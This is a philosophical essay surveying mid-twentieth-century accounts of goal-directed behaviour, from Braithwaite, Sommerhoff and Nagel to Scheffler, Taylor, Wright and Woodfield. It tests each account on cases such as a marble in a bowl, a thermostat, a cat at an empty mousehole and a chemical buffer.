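Dropping the requirement that behavior actually reach its goal answers the problem of goal-failure, but it gives behavior too many goals. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. His example was a cat at a mousehole that would also go after a bowl of cream. In Braithwaite's terms, catching a mouse has one favorable set of conditions and getting cream has another, and the actual conditions, with no mouse and no cream, belong to neither.

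Tugby gives the example of his baby son, who may sometimes have cried at night while his parents were too deeply asleep to hear. We might say that nobody will ever know whether he was crying for milk, for a cuddle, or for someone to play with. But someone who thinks that goals consist in patterns of behavior can't say this so easily, because it implies that there was a fact about the crying beyond the behavior.

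I think the cream example is weaker than it looks, because crouching has nothing to do with getting cream. Suppose that a cat crouching at the hole would catch six out of every ten mice that came out, a cat asleep in the hall would catch one, and either cat would get the cream nearly every time. Crouching makes a large difference to catching mice and hardly any to getting cream, so we can require that the behavior improve the chances of reaching its goal, without mentioning what the cat wants.

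This definition still leaves more than one possible goal. A cat crouching in front of a mouse hole also keeps mice inside, probably more reliably than it catches them. To separate the two goals, we need a new condition, such as a mouse appearing in the middle of the kitchen. A cat that wanted to keep mice in the wall would drive it back to the hole, while a cat that wanted to catch it would cut it off from the hole.

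The same method works when behavior succeeds, and we need it there because successful behavior has many results too. Every time our rat reaches the food, it also reaches the northeast corner of the maze. If we move the food to the southwest corner and let the rat smell its new location, the rat will follow the food, so the northeast corner was not the goal. *Mechanism and purpose (2012)* bases teleological explanation on a similar dependence. On its account, such an explanation requires an invariance between the goal and the means, and a description of how the means lead to the goal.

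Some of the other results would pass Braithwaite's original test better than the food does. The rat's body warms the air in the maze in all eight conditions, whichever passages it runs through, but it gets the food in only seven. The test should therefore require that the changes in the rat's behavior be needed for the result. If the rat had kept running at passage A when A was closed, it would have had no food, but the air would have been just as warm.

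Results that lie along the way to the goal are more troublesome. The rat must reach the food box before it can eat, so it reaches the box in every condition in which it eats, and also in some where the box is empty. The favorable set for reaching the box is therefore at least as large as the set for eating, and the set for leaving the starting place is at least as large as the set for reaching the box. Anyone who measures goals by the size of the set will always prefer the earliest result.

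We can usually identify a goal better by watching where the adjusting stops. A rat that finds the box empty goes on looking, so reaching the box was not all it was after. Once it has eaten enough, it stops. Eating also keeps the rat alive, but the rat makes no further turns in the maze to secure that. The rule works less well for Mallory, who would have turned around at the summit and kept adjusting his steps to get down. Every climb he finished before 1924 had also ended with him back at the bottom, so someone who went only by the record would wrongly conclude that his goal in climbing was to come home.

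### Results that always occur together

Varying the conditions can identify a system's goal only if some condition allows one candidate result to occur without the other. Suppose a sealed tank of fixed size contains gas, a heater, and a device that keeps the temperature at 20 degrees Celsius. The pressure of the gas in such a tank is proportional to its absolute temperature, so the device also keeps the pressure constant. Watching the tank through ten winters would not reveal whether the device was regulating the temperature or the pressure.

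Letting half the gas escape would show whether the device responds to temperature or to pressure. A device that responds to temperature would keep the tank at 20 degrees, with half the old pressure. A device that responds to pressure would, if its heater were strong enough, heat the gas to about 313 degrees, where the old pressure would return. The old temperature and the old pressure had always occurred together only because no gas had escaped.

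Whether we can tell two purposes apart depends on which conditions we consider. Suppose two people bet ten pounds on a game of cards. One plays for the money, and the other only wants to see his opponent lose it. Since each player wins exactly what the other loses, they may play every hand alike, and we can't tell from their play which is greedy and which is spiteful. But if a bystander offers each player ten pounds to call off the game, the greedy one will take it and the spiteful one probably won't.

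Braithwaite could fairly ask us to include the bystander and any other physically possible condition. Many apparent ties would then disappear. For example, rats will work for saccharin, which is sweet but does not feed them, so we can separate sweetness from nourishment even though the two nearly always occur together in the wild. We would then have to decide which of the two a wild rat was after, and the answer "sweetness" might surprise a biologist who thinks rats like sweet things because they are usually nourishing.

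A few ties will remain however many conditions we include. Suppose we train the rat to run to whichever door has a triangle on it. A closed figure with straight sides has three sides exactly when it has three corners, so the favorable set for reaching a door with a three-sided figure is the same as the set for reaching a door with a three-cornered one. Braithwaite's definition identifies a goal only by its favorable set, so it cannot distinguish these two goals.

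For the rat this hardly matters, and we could reasonably say that it has one goal described in two ways. It matters more for people. A child who has to find a three-sided figure may count sides without ever having noticed that the number of corners is the same. She is looking for something with three sides but not, or not yet, for something with three corners. Looking for a thing differs in this way from kicking it, since a child who kicks a three-sided figure also kicks a three-cornered one, whether or not she has noticed the corners. This difference was a problem for the 1943 definition too.

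*Function and teleology* (Beckner, 1969) offers a way to accept such cases without giving up on a scientific description of behavior. Beckner argued that science can do without teleological language because we can describe any phenomenon in other terms. But he also thought that no sentence in those terms would translate a teleological one, though he admitted that he did not see how to prove this. On this view, we could fully describe what the child does with her eyes and fingers, and what would happen if we showed her other figures, but we would still have to say separately that she was looking for three sides.

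## Systems that compensate for disturbance, and the marble in the bowl

Braithwaite's definition could not exclude the stream, because plasticity, as he understood it, depends only on where a thing ends up under different conditions. Two writers of the same period looked instead at how a thing compensates for changes along the way. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff asked what it means for an animal's movements to fit its surroundings. The philosopher Ernest Nagel asked how one part of a system compensates for a change in another, in a 1953 essay, in his book *The Structure of Science* (1961), and again in "Teleology Revisited", two lectures he gave at Columbia University in 1977. The difficult case for both men is a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after someone pushes it.

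### How a gunner's aim fits a plane's path

Sommerhoff wanted one account of goals for people, for living things that have no intentions, and for machines. Nagel approved of this aim, according to Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Sommerhoff's central idea, directive correlation, involves four things:

- An earlier condition that affects both the response and the surroundings. Sommerhoff called it the coenetic variable, from a Greek word for "common".
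- A response by the animal or machine.
- The condition of the surroundings at the moment of the response.
- A later outcome, which depends on whether the response and the surroundings match.

The response is directively correlated with the surroundings if changing the earlier condition would change both, and if each resulting pair would bring about the outcome while mismatched pairs would not.

Suppose a gunner sees a plane, swings his gun and fires one second later. In that second the plane moves five degrees to the right, and the shell is fast enough that we can ignore its flight time. The gunner may first see the plane at any of three positions.

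| Plane when he sees it | Plane when he fires | Gun at 15° left | Gun at 5° right | Gun at 25° right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° left | 15° left | hit | miss | miss |
| Straight ahead | 5° right | miss | hit | miss |
| 20° right | 25° right | miss | miss | hit |

The earlier condition is the plane's position when the gunner sees it. It determines where the plane will be a second later and, through the gunner's eyes and training, where he points the gun. A good gunner therefore hits the plane in every row. A gun bolted in place at 5° right hits the plane in one row, but its aim is not directively correlated with anything, since nothing about the plane changes it.

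This account requires no future cause, because the sighting comes before both the aim and the hit. It doesn't require feedback either. It also covers the snake's strike, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had to classify separately. The frog's position when the snake sees it determines both where the frog is a moment later and where the snake strikes.

The condition about mismatched pairs also rules out some false goals. If the shell burst filled the whole sky, the plane would come down wherever the gun pointed, so the gunner's aim would not be directively correlated with bringing it down. The condition also excludes warming the air in the maze as the rat's goal.

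The idea appealed to mathematically minded people. The British psychiatrist and cyberneticist Ross Ashby worked on it in his private journal, and the journal's index page *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)* lists entries from 1958 in which he put it into set theory. Set theory seems a natural fit because, in the table, a directive correlation picks out three of the nine possible pairs of plane and gun positions.

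The table also shows that the definition treats the two members of each pair alike, which is awkward. If the gun's position is directively correlated with the plane's, the plane's is directively correlated with the gun's, so the definition doesn't make hitting the plane the gunner's goal rather than the pilot's. The definition also has trouble with a gunner whose sights are bent. If his shells pass two meters under the plane at all three positions, his aim is directively correlated with a near miss, though he is trying to hit.

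We can deal with both cases by watching for longer. If planes start to fly faster, the gunner will learn to aim further ahead, while the pilot will not change course to suit the gun. A gunner who sees his shells pass low will straighten his sights. But then a single shot has its goal because of how the gunner would change his shooting, not because of the correlation in the table. This is close to Perry's reason for keeping the word "purpose" for behavior that can be modified.

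### Nagel's system and the state it keeps

Nagel's account begins with a system, *S*, and a state, *G*, that the system is in or can reach. Tugby explains that *G* has to be distinctive of the system. For body temperature, *S* is a human body and *G* is an internal temperature near 37 degrees Celsius.

Several parts of the body affect *G*. The muscles produce heat, the blood vessels of the skin carry it to the surface, and evaporating sweat removes it. Nagel represents the condition of each part by a variable, and the variables together describe the condition of the whole system at a given moment.

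Suppose a person at rest starts walking uphill, and the muscles produce an extra 200 watts of heat. Warming a 70-kilogram body by one degree takes about 245,000 joules, so if nothing else changed, the walker would warm by a degree about every 20 minutes and have a dangerous fever after an hour. Nagel calls such a change a primary variation, a change in one variable that would take the system out of *G* if the others stayed the same.

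In fact the blood vessels in the skin widen and the sweat glands become more active until the body loses the extra 200 watts. On Nagel's account, a system is directed toward *G* if, when a primary variation occurs, its other parts change so that it stays in *G* or returns to it. A cold wind can also cause variation, so the account includes a variable for the environment.

On this account, goal-directedness comes in degrees, because a system may compensate for a wide or a narrow range of primary variations. The body can cope with climbing a hill or with a cold wind, but not with hours of hard work in hot, humid air, where sweat does not evaporate.

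Nagel thought this let scientists keep talking about goals without adding anything to physical causes. Saying that we sweat in order to stay cool describes what sweating contributes to a system organized in this way. According to Tugby, Nagel held that explanations by goals and by mechanisms differ mainly in emphasis, because the first focuses on where a process leads and the second on what produces it.

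In 1977 Nagel defended this view against two others. The first, held by Taylor and Ducasse, connects goals with intentions. Nagel replied that a tadpole turns into a frog without having anything much like a desire or a belief. The second was Mayr's view that goal-directed processes follow a program. Nagel's counterexample was the knee jerk, which follows a program but has no goal. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes 2012) explains that the reflex has no goal because it lacks persistence. If someone holds your leg down, the reflex does not produce the kick in another way.

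Nagel also argued that we can tell a process is goal-directed by watching it, without seeing any program. Okasha answers that how we recognize such a process is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed. That seems right, and it is a problem for Nagel, because a marble in a bowl shows every outward sign of goal-directedness he had described.

### Why the marble is the hard case

The marble is plastic because it reaches the bottom from any side of the bowl, and persistent because it comes back after a push. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls the difficulty of excluding such things the equilibrium problem. Nagel accepted that he had to exclude them. Otherwise, he wrote, the term "goal-directed" would apply to "well nigh all processes" and would no longer distinguish one thing from another.

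The mathematics shows how alike the marble and a thermostat are. Let *x* be the marble's distance from the bottom of the bowl, *x*′ its velocity and *x*″ its acceleration. Near the bottom,

*m x*″ = −*k x* − *c x*′

Here *m* is the marble's mass, *k* depends on how sharply the bowl curves, and *c* is the strength of the friction. The term −*k x* is the force pushing the marble back toward the bottom, which grows as the marble gets further away, and −*c x*′ is the friction that slows it down.

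Now take a room with outdoor temperature *O* and a thermostat set to *S*, whose furnace gives heat in proportion to the shortfall. If *T* is the room's temperature,

*C T*′ = *K* (*S* − *T*) − *h* (*T* − *O*)

*C* is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, *K* is the strength of the furnace's response, and *h* is how fast heat leaks out. If *y* is the difference between the room's temperature and the one at which it settles, this becomes

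*C y*′ = −(*K* + *h*) *y*

Suppose we push the marble 4 centimeters from the bottom and let go, and we open a window until the room is 4 degrees too cold. With *m* = 1, *c* = 2 and *k* = 1 for the marble, and (*K* + *h*)/*C* = 0.5 for the room, the marble's distance from the bottom and the room's temperature error shrink as follows.

| Time (seconds for the marble, tens of minutes for the room) | Marble's distance from the bottom | Room's shortfall |
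|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 cm | 4° |
| 1 | 2.9 cm | 2.4° |
| 2 | 1.6 cm | 1.5° |
| 4 | 0.4 cm | 0.5° |
| 6 | 0.1 cm | 0.2° |

Even if the furnace breaks down, making *K* zero, the room still returns to a steady temperature after every disturbance. It settles at the outdoor temperature, as a cup of coffee settles at the temperature of its room. The furnace changes where the room settles and how fast it gets there.

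A motorized cart on a level track can be built to obey the marble's equation. A sensor measures the cart's distance *x* from a chalk mark, and the motor is programmed to push with a force of −*k x* − *c x*′. The cart has feedback, a reference value and its own source of energy. If it has the same mass as the marble, it also moves exactly as the marble does, so no one could tell them apart from a record of their ordinary movements.

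The marble and the cart go wrong in different ways, however. Friction always takes energy from the marble and the bowl supplies none, so each swing is smaller than the last. If the cart's sensor is slow, the motor pushes according to where the cart was a moment ago, and the swings may grow, like those of the patient with purpose tremor.

### The independence requirement

Nagel adopted Sommerhoff's solution, which was to require that the variables be independent. Within limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. When the marble is 3 centimeters from the bottom, the laws of motion require the force pushing it back to be 3*k*. A furnace, however, can be off or burning at full strength when the room is at 17 degrees.

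Bedau shows that it is hard to say which variables have to be independent, even though the difference looks real. A rule that requires only that at least two independent variables govern the system excludes an ideal marble and an ideal pendulum. It doesn't exclude a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band, because the air temperature changes the band's length and can't be derived from gravity. A pendulum hanging from a drifting balloon also meets this rule, since gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises. Neither has any more of a goal than an ordinary pendulum, and almost every real pendulum is subject to similar influences.

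Counting only the variables that bring a system back does not separate systems with goals from those without. Nagel's example of blood meets this condition. In his simplified version, the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it, keeping it at about 90 percent water. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath also meets the condition, because gravity and magnetism are independent and both bring the bob back, even though adding a magnet does not give a pendulum a goal.

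A rule that excluded the magnetic pendulum because gravity and the magnet do not coordinate would also exclude the kidneys and the muscles. In Bedau's view, these don't coordinate either, since each responds to the water in the blood and not to the other.

### Whether a connected thermostat does any better

The remaining reading, which we drew from comparing the marble in its bowl with a furnace, is that the disturbing variable must be independent of the restoring one. But the thermostat was not controlling the furnace in that comparison.

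If a connected thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room falls to 17, its control law requires the furnace to give exactly 3*K* of heat, just as the bowl must push the marble back with a force of 3*k*. The thermostat's response is no more independent of the disturbance than the bowl's. Bedau makes the general point that when a goal-directed system is working properly, what brings it back balances what disturbs it, so the two are not independent.

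Many real thermostats turn the furnace on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5, so at 20 degrees the furnace may be either on or off. This slack is a small fault that engineers accept so that the furnace doesn't keep switching on and off. One could say that it gives the independence Nagel asked for, but if goal-directedness depended on it, a perfectly accurate thermostat would have no goal.

The philosopher Andrew Woodfield criticized the requirement in 1976, and Nagel replied the next year. Nagel said that the system itself, and not the laws of nature alone, must bring about the balance between disturbance and correction. His example was Watt's governor. When the governor is not hitched to the steam engine, its arms can spread to any angle at any engine speed, because no known law connects the two. Hitching it up creates the connection. If a law of nature tied the arms to the engine speed, the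 engine and its governor would not be a goal-directed system.

Bedau answers that we can take the marble's system apart too. If we smash the bowl or slice off its sides, the force that brings the marble back no longer balances the push. The marble's return also depends partly on how the system is put together, so Nagel's revised condition does not exclude the marble.

Smashing the bowl is not quite the same as unhitching the governor, though, because the unhitched governor still has arms that can spread, while a smashed bowl supplies no restoring force that could vary on its own. A fairer test would replace the bowl with a flexible sheet whose slope someone underneath can change by hand. At 3 centimeters from the center, the force on the marble along the slope could then have any value up to the marble's weight. So the laws of motion connect the marble's distance with the force on it only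 together with the shape of the bowl, just as they connect the furnace with the room only together with the wiring. In the sense in which the thermostat passes Nagel's test, the marble passes it too.

The two systems still differ in how they can be taken apart. Someone can cut the thermostat's wire, which carries hardly any energy, and leave a furnace that still burns and a room that still cools. The bowl has no such wire, because the slope that makes the force depend on the marble's position also supplies the force. The same distinction separated the sound-seeking torpedo from the magnetic one. The independence requirement gives the right answers as a rough way of drawing this distinction. But because it refers to parts and their connections, it needs an account of the right way to divide a system, as Wimsatt said of feedback.

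### Laws that somebody has discovered

Another problem is that Nagel wrote of *known* laws. If a system has a goal only when no known law connects its variables, it could lose its goal when physicists discover such a law.

Nagel seems to have accepted this. Suppes quotes a passage from *The Structure of Science* in which Nagel recalls that physicists before Newton thought falling bodies and rising smoke had the goal of reaching their natural places. Better physics explained these motions without goals. Nagel concluded that it was at least an open question whether the distinction between systems with and without goals always has an objective basis. Suppes reports that in 1977 Nagel still did not find it unacceptable that independence depends on the laws we know, and calls this an honest admission of a common state of science.

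It is honest, but it doesn't fit well with the rest of Nagel's account. He wanted goal-directedness to depend on how a system's parts are organized. Newton's explanation of the falling stone didn't change the stone, so it would be better to say that earlier physicists were wrong about the stone than that it used to have a goal.

### Complication and chemical buffers

Another proposal, from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, is that the causal connection between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. The guided missile and the woodpecker hunting for grubs would meet this condition, but the marble would not.

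Bedau answers by describing a contraption in which a steel bob hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, over an electromagnet, and the whole thing is suspended from a second pendulum in a chamber without gravity. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature, which changes the length of the band. The connections are now very indirect, but the contraption has no goal that the simple pendulum lacked.

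Chemistry supplies a more ordinary counterexample. A buffer is a mixture that resists changes in acidity, which chemists measure by pH, with lower numbers for more acid. Take a liter of water containing 0.1 mole of acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, and 0.1 mole of sodium acetate, its salt. The pH is

pH = 4.76 + log₁₀ (acetate / acetic acid)

The amounts of acetate and acetic acid are equal, so the pH is 4.76. Adding 0.01 mole of a strong acid converts some of the acetate to acetic acid, leaving 0.09 mole of acetate and 0.11 mole of acetic acid, and the pH falls only to 4.67. The same addition would lower the pH of a liter of pure water from 7 to 2.

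If *G* is a pH between 4.6 and 4.9, the added acid is a primary variation, and the change in the acetate compensates for it. The case for independence is also stronger for the buffer than for the marble. A chemist can put any amount of strong acid in one bottle and any amount of acetate in another, and no law of chemistry connects the two until someone mixes them. Nagel said much the same about the governor before anyone connects it to the engine.

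The buffer only reduces the disturbance, since the pH stays at 4.67 and never climbs back to 4.76. If that disqualified the buffer, it would also disqualify the heater in the earlier calculation, which settled at 19.6 degrees with a setting of 20, and a steam engine with Watt's governor, which runs a little slower under a heavier load.

The body controls the acidity of its blood with both a buffer and something more like a thermostat. Bicarbonate takes up added acid directly, as the acetate does. If the blood still becomes more acidic, receptors in the brain and arteries respond, and the animal breathes faster, which removes carbon dioxide and makes the blood less acidic. The receptors use very little energy, and the muscles that move the chest get theirs from food. On an account based on signals, the breathing can therefore count as goal-directed while the bicarbonate reaction does not.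 Nagel's condition gives no clear reason for treating them differently.

Requiring negative feedback instead, as Rosenblueth and colleagues did, would exclude both the marble and the acetate. Tugby thinks this requirement fits well with Nagel's condition, because it is hard to think of a feedback system whose variables are tied together by the laws of nature. But he also takes from Nissen the objection that it brings back the problem of goals that do not exist.

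Nagel's account may also be too narrow without that addition. Ehring's lottery example, which was a problem for plasticity, is at least as much of a problem for persistence. People buy lottery tickets in order to win, but once they have bought them, they can do nothing to make up for an unlucky draw.

### Whether the marble would have to benefit someone

Bedau thinks the search for another condition on the variables was a mistake. In his view, the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom does nobody any good. He imagines a creature whose organ of balance is a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The creature stays upright if the object stays at the bottom, so the object's return there benefits the creature. People might also use a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is steady. In both cases the marble rolls as it did before, but its rolling now has a purpose.

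Bedau argues that a complicated solar system could contain a simple equilibrium system as a part, and nothing in it would thereby have a goal. So when the marble is part of a creature or of somebody's equipment, being part of a larger system is not enough to make the difference.

In Bedau's view, water is good for a plant because the plant has interests of its own, such as surviving, that don't depend on what anyone else thinks. Water flowing into a bath keeps the whirlpool over the drain going, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, which can't be better or worse off. Bedau also distinguishes his view from the idea that a thing has a goal when people take an interest in where it ends up. A person may care very much whether a marble returns without giving it a goal, and there are probably undiscovered forms of life whose goals interest nobody.

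The examples are good, but they don't fully support Bedau's argument, because benefit may explain what a thing is for without explaining what goal it is pursuing. Tugby points out that a coat peg has a function when we hang coats on it, although it is too simple to have goals. The marble in the organ of balance seems similar. Its rolling has acquired a function, but it is the creature that has the goal of staying upright.

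Some steering benefits nobody, such as that of the torpedo that chases its own submarine. Bedau offers benefit only as a necessary condition, and adds in a note that it may be enough for an appropriate person to have believed or intended that the system would be of value. That covers the torpedo, because the navy intended it to be useful, but it again makes the torpedo's goal depend on its makers.

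### Measuring persistence and plasticity

The biologist Daniel McShea and his colleagues instead count the marble as goal-directed. They treat persistence and plasticity as measurable matters of degree, and do not look for a condition that separates systems with goals from those without. Tugby cites work by McShea and by Babcock for the suggestion that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, though much less so than a homing missile. Rosenblueth and Wiener would probably have agreed, since by 1950 they were willing to count even a weighted roulette wheel.

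Nagel thought a term that applied to nearly everything would be useless. That is a good objection to a word that sorts things into two groups, but a weak one to a quantity, since temperature is useful to measure even though every object has one.

Measuring persistence also avoids relying on our sense of which things obviously have goals, so we don't have to decide first whether the marble has one. Okasha notes that Nagel and Mayr both assumed they already knew which things are goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases. He doubts that they were entitled to this assumption, partly because "goal-directed" is not a technical term in biology.

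Within one kind of system, it is easy to measure how large a disturbance the system can compensate for. If a marble rolls without slipping in a bowl 5 centimeters deep, it will come back from any push that starts it at less than about 0.84 meters per second, and a harder push will send it over the rim. The limit is higher in a deeper bowl. Similarly, if a house loses 200 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside, a 5,000-watt furnace can hold it at 20 degrees until the outside temperature falls below −5.

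Comparing the marble with the house is harder, because one figure is a speed and the other a temperature. We could compare the share of its usual disturbances that each can correct. A marble in a bowl on a quiet shelf would then score almost perfectly, but it would lose most of that score if someone moved the bowl to a fishing boat. This is the old difficulty of counting the conditions in Braithwaite's favorable set.

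Persistence alone also, strangely, ranks a marble at the bottom of a deep well above a cat, since the marble will return after any push a person could give it, while the cat may leave a mousehole after an hour. Plasticity partly corrects this. A marble rolling down a gentle slope stops against a matchstick laid across its path, but a cat will walk around a chair to get to a mouse.

McShea and Babcock counted the guidance systems of the beetle and the torpedo. The same method would also rank the cat far above the marble in the well, but an investigator has to look inside the animal to count its guidance systems.

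## Defining purpose by what explains the behavior

Two women run down the same street at the same speed. One wants to catch the bus ahead of her, and the other runs every morning and hasn't noticed the bus. Braithwaite and Nagel would have to tell them apart by what each would do if the bus turned a corner, but it is more natural to ask why each is running.

After 1959, several philosophers began to look for the goal in what explains the behavior instead of in the behavior's pattern. Perry had seen the need for this in 1917, when he refused to say that a furnace lights because lighting will warm the room. The later philosophers disagreed about what the explanation should include. Scheffler appealed to what the animal had learned, Charles Taylor to what the goal requires, Larry Wright to what such behavior tends to bring about, and Andrew Woodfield to what the animal wants.

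### The mice it caught before

Scheffler, whose examples had damaged Braithwaite's definition, also suggested what might replace it. Past learning can explain an animal's present behavior. Suppose a kitten hears scratching behind a wall, settles down in front of a hole, and catches the mouse that comes out. After a few such successes, it crouches at every mousehole it finds. If it later crouches at an empty hole, its earlier catches explain why. Because those catches have already happened, the explanation requires neither a mouse in the hole nor a cause in the future.

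The same history also rules out the bowl of cream as the cat's goal. No cream ever came out of a mousehole, so cream doesn't help explain why the cat crouches there.

Psychologists were already studying learning of this kind. The American behaviorist B. F. Skinner distinguished respondent behavior, which a stimulus triggers, from operant behavior, which becomes more or less frequent depending on what follows it. Salivating when food is in the mouth is respondent, and a rat's pressing a lever that delivers food is operant. Skinner claimed that "operant behavior is essentially the field of purpose". Ringen (1976) examined this claim using Charles Taylor's analysis of goals and concluded that the analysis gives it fairly limited support.

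The restriction is understandable, because animals do many things they never learned. A young spider spins a good web at its first attempt, so no earlier web of its own can explain the behavior. The webs of its ancestors might, since spiders that spun badly left fewer descendants, but that would be an explanation by natural selection, not learning.

### Behavior that the goal requires

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor of 1950) held that behavior has a purpose when it occurs because the animal and its surroundings are in a state in which the goal requires that behavior. If a cat can cross a fence only through the left gap, it takes that gap, and likewise for the right. The same law, stated in terms of reaching the far side of the fence, covers both movements.

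Ducasse had pointed out that a plant's need for moisture does not explain why its soil is moist. Taylor could agree, because soil does not become moist whenever a plant needs water, but the cat does take whichever gap it needs. Bennett based his own theory of goals on this idea.

Taylor's law seems to apply to the marble in the bowl too. Whenever the marble is partway up the side, it must roll down to reach the bottom, and it does. Taylor therefore had to add that the law must be basic. Gravity and the slope explain everything the marble does, so the law about the bottom only summarizes their effects.

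This addition exposed Taylor to an objection from the Oxford physiologist Denis Noble, who published it in 1967 and recalled the exchange in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2022). If the cat goes left one day and right another, a physiologist expects its nervous system to differ in some way between the two days. But if there is always such a difference, an account of the nerves should explain each movement without mentioning the far side of the fence, just as gravity explains the marble. Taylor seemed to need cases in which behavior differs without any corresponding difference in the nerves, and Noble found it hard to accept that such cases exist.

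Taylor replied that he did not need one. Researchers might find a neural event for every piece of behavior, yet find nothing in common among those events that physiology could describe. The movements would still form a pattern, since each of them gets the cat across the fence. In that case only the description of the behavior would explain it. A rough parallel is people leaving a theater when the fire alarm rings. A physiologist could trace each person's muscle contractions but would not learn from them why everybody left.

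Noble countered that this made the validity of teleological explanation a conceptual question rather than an empirical one, and he still thought so in 2022. He was right that brain recordings could not refute Taylor merely by showing a neural event for each movement, since Taylor now accepted that there would be one. But whether those events are orderly is an empirical question. If physiologists found one simple kind of event before every approach to food, and could calculate from it which way the animal would turn, Taylor's reply would fail for that animal.

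### Wright's two conditions

Wright began by revising Taylor's formula. He worked on it in papers from 1968 onward and in his book *Teleological explanations* (1976). As Koons (1998) sets out the result, *B* occurs for the sake of *G* just in case:

1. *B* tends to bring about *G*.
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

Replacing "required for" with "tends to bring about" solves a problem. If both gaps in the fence are open, crossing it requires neither in particular, and Taylor's law does not explain why the cat takes the left one. On Wright's version, going through the left gap tends to get the cat across, and this is enough even if the right gap would have worked as well. A tendency also allows for exceptions, so the cat can fail to cross and still have been trying to.

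The most important word in the definition is "because". The marble meets the first condition, since rolling down tends to bring it to the bottom of the bowl. It fails the second, since the result of rolling makes no difference to whether it rolls. If we lay a strip of glue halfway down the bowl, rolling no longer brings the marble to the bottom, but the marble still starts to roll every time we free it and put it back on the rim. A cat, by contrast, would eventually stop going to a hole where it never caught anything.

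Wright called this kind of explanation a consequence-etiology. An etiology is an account of causes, and here the cause is a fact about the behavior's usual consequences. This cause need not lie in the future. We may keep away from a dog because it tends to bite, even if it is asleep and never bites anyone again.

In *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, Lowell Nissen argued that Wright had not removed the threat of reverse causation for nonhuman behavior, and that intentional human action does not have a consequence-etiology at all. The second objection is serious because Wright had treated human action as the basic case, from which we extend talk of goals to other things by metaphor. A simple example suggests that Wright was wrong about human action. Someone who takes a useless pill to cure a headache acts because she *believes* that it tends to cure headaches.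 The pill has no such tendency, so the tendency cannot explain why she takes it.

For animals, it is hard to say what has the tendency. The cat's crouching in front of this empty hole has no tendency to produce a mouse, but crouching in front of mouseholes in general does, and the earlier results of such crouching can explain why the cat does it now. If Wright's conditions are about the general kind of behavior, they include Scheffler's proposal and also cover natural selection, so they apply to the spider too. But the conditions then explain the present act by the consequences of earlier, similar acts instead of its own.

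The sociologist Douglas Porpora objected in 1980 that Wright's analysis was ambiguous. In *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology*, Ringen defended the ambiguity because it lets Wright easily answer counterexamples to Porpora's own analysis, and he concluded that some operant behavior is goal-directed after all. He also noted that the way common sense handles some of these counterexamples suggests that goals are closely connected with belief and desire, an idea less welcome to a behaviorist.

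### Wanting, and something like it

According to Okasha, Woodfield argued in *Teleology* (1976) that our core concept of a goal involves wanting to achieve it, and that we also have a broader concept, which applies to any process that arises from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. The core concept resembles Richard Taylor's account of purpose as belief and desire. The broader one can also apply to things that have no beliefs or desires.

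Experiments on rats show that behavior can depend on what an animal wants as well as on what it has learned. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson trains a rat to press a lever for food and then uses conditioning to make that food unattractive. If the rat goes on pressing as before, he counts the pressing as a habit. If it presses less, he counts the pressing as goal-directed, because it depends on whether the rat still wants the food. A rat of each kind may have exactly the same record of presses and pellets during training, so we can't tell from that record alone which one was pressing to get food.

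Dickinson also requires the animal to be sensitive to the causal connection between act and result. If the food starts to depend on a different action, the animal must be able to learn this. This requirement is close to Wright's "because", applied within one animal's life. Okasha thinks it is too strict because it demands the causal knowledge used in reasoning such as "if I did this, I would get that", and an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to reason like this.

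Others doubt that wants cause behavior in the sense Woodfield needs. The philosopher Kathy Wilkes, who ran seminars on goal-directed behavior with Noble in the 1980s, agreed with him that intentions cannot cause actions as nerve impulses cause muscles to contract. Noble reports in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy that she also thought that when we say what someone intends, we are not usually claiming that a physical state corresponds to that particular intention. If she was right, it is harder to say what a plant or a machine would need inside it to resemble a person who wants something.

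### Four test cases

The marble and the thermostat have been problem cases for definitions of purpose since 1950, and the cat at the empty hole since 1959. In the fourth case, a boy who has never picked a lock pokes a hairpin into the lock of a cupboard. The hairpin is far too thick to turn anything, and he gives up.

| Account | Marble in a bowl | Thermostat | Experienced cat at an empty mousehole | Boy with the hairpin |
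|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheffler: past learning | No goal | No goal | Goal | No goal |
| Charles Taylor: required for the goal | No goal | No goal | Goal only if the cat's view of the situation counts | Goal only if the boy's view of the situation counts |
| Wright: occurs because it tends to bring about the goal | No goal | Goal, by way of its builder | Goal | No goal |
| Woodfield: wanting, or something like it | No goal | Goal by analogy at most | Goal | Goal |

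All four accounts exclude the marble, which Nagel had struggled to exclude, and their reasons don't depend on which variables are independent. The marble has learned nothing, and gravity and the slope explain its movements at the basic level. It would start to roll whether or not rolling led anywhere, and nothing inside it resembles a want.

The proposals of Scheffler, Taylor and Woodfield differ on whether a thermostat has a goal. On Scheffler's it has none, because it doesn't learn. Taylor's must also exclude it, because the same metal strip bends and closes the same switch every time, and that explains the furnace's lighting as simply as gravity explains the marble's rolling. Woodfield might say that the thermostat has a goal because the dial setting is like a want and the bending of the strip is like a belief about the temperature. The main objection is that the strip alone explains the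 whole pattern, and Bennett argues in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that we should not speak of wants and beliefs where one simple mechanism does so. Bennett was writing about real wants and beliefs, so Woodfield could still say that the thermostat has a goal in the broader sense, though the analogy is weak.

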